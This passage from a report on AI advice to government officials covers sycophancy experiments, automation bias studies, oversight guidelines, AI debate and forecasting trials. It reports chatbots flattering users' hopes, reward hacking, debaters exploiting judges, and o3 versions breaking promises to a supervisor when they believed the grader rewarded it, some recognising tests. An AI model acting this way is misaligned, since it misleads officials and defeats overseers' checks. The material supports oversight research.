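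Egorov and Sonin show that someone can measure how much the advice depends on the facts by separately changing what users say they want and what they say they already believe. In a simplified example, a minister asks a chatbot how many jobs a subsidy would create. The evidence points to 1,000, but only the chatbot has seen it. The chatbot's answer is a weighted average of the evidence (60 per cent), the number the minister expects (10 per cent) and the number the minister hopes for (30 per cent). The minister does not know these weights, and asks three times in separate chats.

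| Number the minister expects | Number the minister hopes for | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,800 |

Raising the expected number by 1,000 adds 100 to the answer, so expectations have a weight of 10 per cent. Raising the hoped-for number by 1,000 adds 300, so hopes have a weight of 30 per cent. If the weights add up to 100 per cent, the evidence has the other 60. The minister can then recover what the evidence indicates:

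(2,500 − 10% × 4,000 − 30% × 5,000) ÷ 60% = 1,000

A real chatbot may not follow such a neat rule, and its answers vary between attempts, so officials would need to ask many times and average the results. Even then, knowing about the tilt would not let them fully correct for it. If new evidence doubled the estimate to 2,000 jobs, the answer would rise by only 600, and ordinary variation could hide part of that increase. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that users who understand the tilt still learn less than they would from an adviser without it.

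They also find that the distortion is most harmful when people's beliefs differ from their wishes. In the example, a minister who correctly expects 1,000 jobs but hopes for 5,000 would get an answer of 2,200. A sceptical minister in charge of a popular subsidy could easily be in that position.

### Whether people take the advice

A biased answer can still improve a decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, giving it away and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell them what they wanted to hear.

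The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average. The gap between those who started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted it would grow. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect but did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot slightly improved accuracy.

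This is compatible with Egorov and Sonin's theory. The minister who expected 4,000 jobs and was told 2,500 has moved closer to the truth, even though 2,500 is still two and a half times the true number. But the participants in the experiment had no manifesto to defend, and a minister may be less willing to change course.

#### Experiments with officials

Research on officials mostly concerns algorithms that score individual people or cases. Researchers worry that officials will follow an algorithm's advice despite warning signs (automation bias), or follow it only when it agrees with what they already believe (selective adherence).

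Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. The first, with 605 participants, compared how readily people followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent one from a human expert, and found no automation bias. The second, with 904 participants, also found none, but people followed predictions more readily when these fitted stereotypes about a social group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

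The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the experiment where there had been no recent scandal.

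Evidence from actual decisions is also fairly encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied American staff who screen telephone reports of child maltreatment with the help of a computerised risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the software. However, they could check the scores against other information about each case, while an official asking a chatbot about the long-run effects of a housing programme may have nothing to compare the answer with.

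#### When surprising advice is convenient

These studies did not test how officials respond to counterintuitive policy advice, so it is unclear whether officials would ignore it or use it when it suited them. The political cases on record are more consistent with officials using it when it suited them. Moynihan took from *Urban Dynamics* a general argument against programmes his administration already disliked, and DOGE was already looking for contracts to cancel when it asked for a list.

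Chatbots probably make it easier to use advice selectively. Suppose a chatbot endorses a minister's favourite policy in one out of five attempts, whatever the wording. A minister who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one endorsement, and can show colleagues that answer without the others. By contrast, rerunning Forrester's model took skill, and his critics could examine the equations. A minister can also easily ignore unwelcome advice from a chatbot, because closing the window leaves no report that anyone has to answer.

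Researchers could test whether officials stop questioning an AI adviser as soon as they get the answer they want. They could give officials from rival parties the same surprising recommendation, which would suit one party's programme and not the other's, and let them ask for further answers. The list of prompts would show when each official stopped asking.

### Guidelines for officials who use chatbots

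Official guidance often tells civil servants to check a chatbot's output but doesn't specify what to look for. Helming and Marsh offer more specific guidelines in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (AlgorithmWatch, June 2026). These apply whenever a chatbot could influence the goal, the options or the reasons for a decision. Under the guidelines, one named person is responsible for using the chatbot, challenging its answers and keeping a short record of what they accepted or rejected. A second person checks the record, and the team reviews a sample of past work from time to time.

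Some research supports naming people in this way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier work in which automation bias declined when people had to account for their decisions. The same review found that time pressure and complex tasks, both common in government offices, can make people rely too much on a machine.

Helming and Marsh illustrate the process with an invented official, Alex, who is writing a briefing on traffic congestion. Alex lists the main interests and trade-offs before opening the chatbot, so that a manager can later see what changed. This step takes only a few minutes and may be the most valuable, because people who write down their own view first can't later mistake the chatbot's framing for it.

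The guidelines recommend a "swap test" for sycophancy, in which the official asks a similar question with a different audience or concern and sees whether the advice changes. The official has to choose a change that shouldn't affect the right answer. The chatbot recommends charging drivers when Alex asks for the best approach to congestion, but public transport when Alex asks how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for poorer commuters. It may be right both times, because the second question has a different objective. Alex could test it better by asking how much a charge reduces peak traffic and changing only the description of the person asking. The chatbot's estimate, 15 to 25 per cent, should be the same for a cycling group and a motorists' club. Alex sensibly sends that figure to the department's analysts as well.

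A chatbot can give the same answer to every version of a question and still be wrong, for example if every version leads it to the same misleading website. Helming and Marsh partly address this by telling officials to also consult experts and ordinary databases, and to treat similar answers from several chatbot users as the result of a shared influence rather than as agreement. These precautions help most when the official can find someone who knows the answer.

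The record's more basic weakness is that the person under review writes it. An official who tried five wordings of a prompt can report only one. Software that saved every prompt automatically would make this harder and help departments answer freedom-of-information requests, though it might lead some officials to use their private phones instead. Helming and Marsh give an invented example but no trial results. A department could run its own trial by planting errors in chatbot answers and comparing how many go unnoticed with and without the extra steps.

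The process also relies on a manager who can send work back. The guidelines cover Wildberger's sessions of an hour or two if they shape his policy ideas, but few people in a ministry can make the minister redo his work.

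## Checking AI advice that officials cannot work out for themselves

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read in a day, but mathematicians were able to accept it the next day because he had released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

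The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements that the proof met. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Two independent tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matched the vetted statement exactly. Several separately written programs accepted the proof.

Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the outside mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own computer checks found no errors. His guide for human readers was already 265 pages long on 22 November, and it still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

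Advice to stop building cheap homes can't meet even the first requirement, because people haven't agreed on a statement of what makes a city better. There are also no rules from which a computer could derive how many people will move to get a home, so it can check a model's arithmetic but not whether the model's curves are right.

AI systems are also less capable at this kind of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It explains that reinforcement learning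 is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in housing policy is both, so a system's ability to prove theorems shouldn't lead an official to trust its housing advice.

### Debate between two AI systems

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI work that people could not have produced or checked unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one well-known method, in which two AI systems answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

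Irving and colleagues show how this could work for a simulation too long for the judge to follow. Suppose the council builds its 1,600 homes in the invented town, and two systems disagree about the result. One predicts 10,750 workers after four years, and the other predicts 10,900. The judge asks both about year two, and both give 10,600. For year three, one gives 10,700 and the other 10,800. The judge now has to work out only year three. At the end of year two, the town's score was 400 above the other towns' scores. A quarter of 400 is 100, so the town gains 100 workers and 10,700 is right. Eight such questions would be enough to find a false step in one of Forrester's 250-year runs.

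This settles what follows from the model, but not whether people really move at that rate. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never revealed. Likewise, nobody can observe how many people will move to homes that don't exist yet. The halving method also fails if the simulation contains random events.

The 2018 paper tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when two programs took turns choosing them, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The program arguing for the false digit had to commit to that digit in advance.

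#### Experiments with human judges

Later experiments gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with one adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

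Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two AI systems argued opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned side in another 448. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

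The single-adviser sessions show how people respond when an AI system contradicts them. The table gives the share who ended up accepting the adviser's position.

| The person's first answer | Adviser agreed with it | Adviser contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% | 50.7% |
| Wrong | 81.1% | 74.7% |

When the adviser contradicted them, people accepted its advice 75 per cent of the time if it was right and 51 per cent if it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not very well. Suppose an adviser is right 30 per cent of the time when it contradicts officials. If officials judged that advice as well as these people did, only about 39 per cent of what they accepted would be right.

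*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an official who asks a chatbot for a recommendation is in much the same position as these people. The comparison is probably too pessimistic about chatbots in one way, because nobody assigns them to argue for a falsehood half the time.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in five experiments with 507 people. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would average 50 per cent. The debate group started below that level and finished not far above it, and some of its improvement may have come from people guessing again.

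Combining separate votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A ministry could easily copy this by having several officials read a debate and vote before they talk to one another. Replacing the officials with AI judges would be riskier. Debate made one AI judge, GPT-5.2, more accurate, but most others did not improve significantly, and one small model became much worse.

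Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising the right answer. This may be the biggest obstacle to using debate for policy. Two AI systems may know far more than a mayor about published housing research, but if neither knows whether firms will come to the town, the mayor cannot find out from their debate.

#### Questions without an answer key

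Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they know, so that they can score the judges. These experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether debate helps people choose between more homes and lower unemployment. Irving and colleagues recognised that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. A debate could still make the policy choice clearer, for example if one system pointed out that the other's forecast counts a retired widow's flat as a flat for a job seeker.

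Long-run forecasts pose a different difficulty because a debate follows one line of argument, while the case for or against a housing programme usually combines many weak pieces of evidence. A debater could win by refuting one poor study even if nine others support the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They expected this to need testing, since people find such arguments hard to judge.

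### Smaller questions and written critiques

Another approach, decomposition, breaks a hard question into parts that a person can answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites the summarising of whole books as an early success, but notes that tests of scalable oversight remain limited. For the 1,600 homes, a council might ask:

- how many tenants would come from outside the town
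- how many jobs each newcomer would bring
- whether employers want the land
- how much extra unemployment the council would accept in order to house more people

The council could answer the first question from tenancy records in similar towns and the third by asking firms. Economists may disagree about the second, and the fourth is a political choice.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for research on AI safety. Current methods divide a question into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts however finely the question is divided. Dividing it still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but small errors add up. If a conclusion depends on four independent answers, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, all four will be right only 66 per cent of the time.

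Decomposition and debate can also be combined. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems that disagreed reduced their dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge could check, instead of trying to win. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average. A similar procedure might have helped HUD's committee and the MIT group, who argued about the whole model.

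A simpler method is to have one AI system criticise another's answer before a person or a third system judges it. This would probably help most with mistakes that anyone can confirm once someone points them out. Keepin needed inside access to discover that the IIASA study's input file and its published tables gave different prices for coal plants. An AI critic with the same files could look for every such mismatch, and an official could confirm each one by comparing two numbers.

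Critiques can also improve training. Systems trained to score well with an automatic judge often learn reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the judge was supposed to reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking when the training included a critique than when the judge worked without one. But in another recent experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, AI debaters gave more accurate answers to mathematical problems and also learned to exploit the judge.

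None of these methods solves the problem of a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight in four games, including debate, in which the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

### What training on approval rewards

Developers often train language models by having people compare answers, then making the kind they prefer more likely. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, the training rewards whatever convinces them.

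The table of people's responses to a single adviser shows what could happen if training rewarded the adviser whenever the person ended up accepting its position. People who were wrong accepted its position 81 per cent of the time when it agreed with them and 75 per cent of the time when it corrected them, a difference small enough to be chance. People who were right accepted its position 90 per cent of the time when it agreed with them, but only 51 per cent of the time when it contradicted them. An adviser that could not tell who was right would therefore get the most reward by agreeing with everyone. If it had to defend a surprising recommendation, it would get more reward by learning to argue better, whether or not the recommendation was true.

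Approval is some evidence of truth, because true contradictions were more convincing than false ones. Training could strengthen that link by rewarding answers only after someone has checked them, but checking the effects of a housing programme might take 20 years.

#### Acting on what the grader wants

A system can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a system aiming for a high score behaves the same as one aiming to do the job properly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

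Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

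| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mostly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports.

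These experiments were quite different from policy advice. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. The grader in the documents scored code automatically, and nobody has run the same test with a minister's approval in place of the grader's score. All the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method substantially before it worked reliably.

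Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised when they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. If an AI adviser behaves well because it expects a grader to check its work, good test results are weaker evidence about advice that nobody will check. A department testing an adviser should therefore mix its test questions with ordinary work, so that they are harder to recognise.

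### Forecasting records and rival models

Sensitivity auditing and the Aqua Book's reviews require someone to examine how a model works. An official who can't look inside an AI adviser can still check whether its predictions come true.

An official can ask an adviser for probabilities and later compare them with events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Rahman and colleagues used this score to compare judges' confidence with their accuracy. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50 per cent confidence.

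A record needs a fair number of forecasts, because an adviser who guesses will get at least four out of five yes-or-no questions right 19 per cent of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 only 0.6 per cent of the time. Twenty forecasts about one town in one year provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones, since a single recession could decide most of them. The official should choose the questions, because an adviser can build an impressive record from easy predictions, such as that there will be at least one polio outbreak.

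Officials can't check forecasts about the effects of policies that the government rejects. A good record of forecasting next year's rents is also weak evidence that an adviser can predict how a neighbourhood will look in 2060, especially if the adviser takes more care over questions that someone will score.

Comparing independently built models can help when there is no track record to check. The official gives separate teams the same question and data, and asks each to write down its assumptions before seeing the others' results. Agreement may only reflect shared mistakes, as it can with language models from different companies. Disagreement is often more useful, because it shows the official what to measure. The official may have to prompt it, for example by asking one team to assume that newcomers bring jobs and another to assume that they don't.

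### A surprising housing recommendation on trial

Suppose an AI adviser tells the invented town's council not to build the 1,600 homes, because unemployment would eventually rise from 10 to 16.7 per cent. The council finds this hard to believe. It asks the adviser to predict what would happen if the town built only 400 homes, opening on 1 January 2028. It also commissions two rival models, one in which each newcomer brings a job and one in which newcomers ignore housing. The models give these predictions:

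| | Adviser's model | Newcomers bring jobs | Newcomers ignore housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers by 31 December 2028 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Empty homes on that date | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Jobs on that date | 9,000 | 9,100 | 9,000 |
| Unemployment on that date | 10.9% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Where unemployment would settle with all 1,600 homes | 16.7% | 8.6% | 10.0% |

Tenancy records would show by the end of 2028 whether people had moved to the town for the homes. If hardly anyone had, the adviser's explanation would be wrong. If about 100 people had, the council would still need to find out whether they had brought jobs. It would have to look at unemployment in the whole town, not just at whether the newcomers had work, because they might have taken jobs that residents would otherwise have got.

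The models' predictions there differ by only one percentage point. If a town's unemployment rate typically strays from its trend by about a point each year for unrelated reasons, nobody can tell from one town's figures which model is right. The national government could pair similar towns and choose by lottery which one in each pair builds first. It would pause the programme if unemployment in the building towns rose by more than 0.4 points relative to the others, which is halfway between the two predictions. Using this rule, the government would pick the wrong model about one time in six with eight pairs, and about one time in 20 with 22 pairs. It should write down the rule, the dates and its measure of success before the homes open, so that nobody can change the trial's purpose afterwards.

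Building in stages limits the damage if the adviser is right. With 400 homes, unemployment in the invented town would settle at 11.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent with all 1,600. If the adviser is wrong, people will wait longer than necessary for the other 1,200 homes. A trial is also hard to reverse, because the council can stop building but can't demolish the first 400 homes without evicting their tenants.

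The result may also not apply to a national programme, because unemployment does not rise if every town builds homes. The trial could therefore confirm the adviser's model of one town and still lead a national government to the wrong decision. People moving between the paired towns would also distort the comparison, so the government should choose pairs that are far apart.

### Slow and irreversible effects

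A one-year trial cannot test the slower parts of Forrester's argument, in which homes age over decades and take land that future employers might have wanted. Officials could keep monitoring the trial towns, but the comparison would end soon, when the towns that built second also had new homes. Making those towns wait 20 years would preserve the comparison but leave people without homes they need.

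Policies that should do harm before they do good are even harder to check, because their early results look like failure. The official can ask the adviser what other signs should appear before the benefits do if the advice is right. After demolition, for example, firms might apply to build on the cleared land by the third year. If the adviser can't name any such sign, the official would have to trust the advice for years before being able to check it.

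Some of these signs can appear before anyone does anything irreversible. Demolition is supposed to create jobs by giving land to employers, so a city could first offer them land that is already empty. If no firm wants it, as happened with many of Detroit's lots, clearing occupied homes is unlikely to bring jobs. If firms do want it, the city has confirmed one necessary condition without moving anyone out.

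Other policies cannot be tried on a small scale first. If one country had stopped using the oral polio vaccine before the rest, virus from its neighbours could have caused the outbreaks that the polio team wanted to prevent. Officials could still ask for outbreak forecasts with dates attached and keep enough vaccine ready in case those forecasts were too low.
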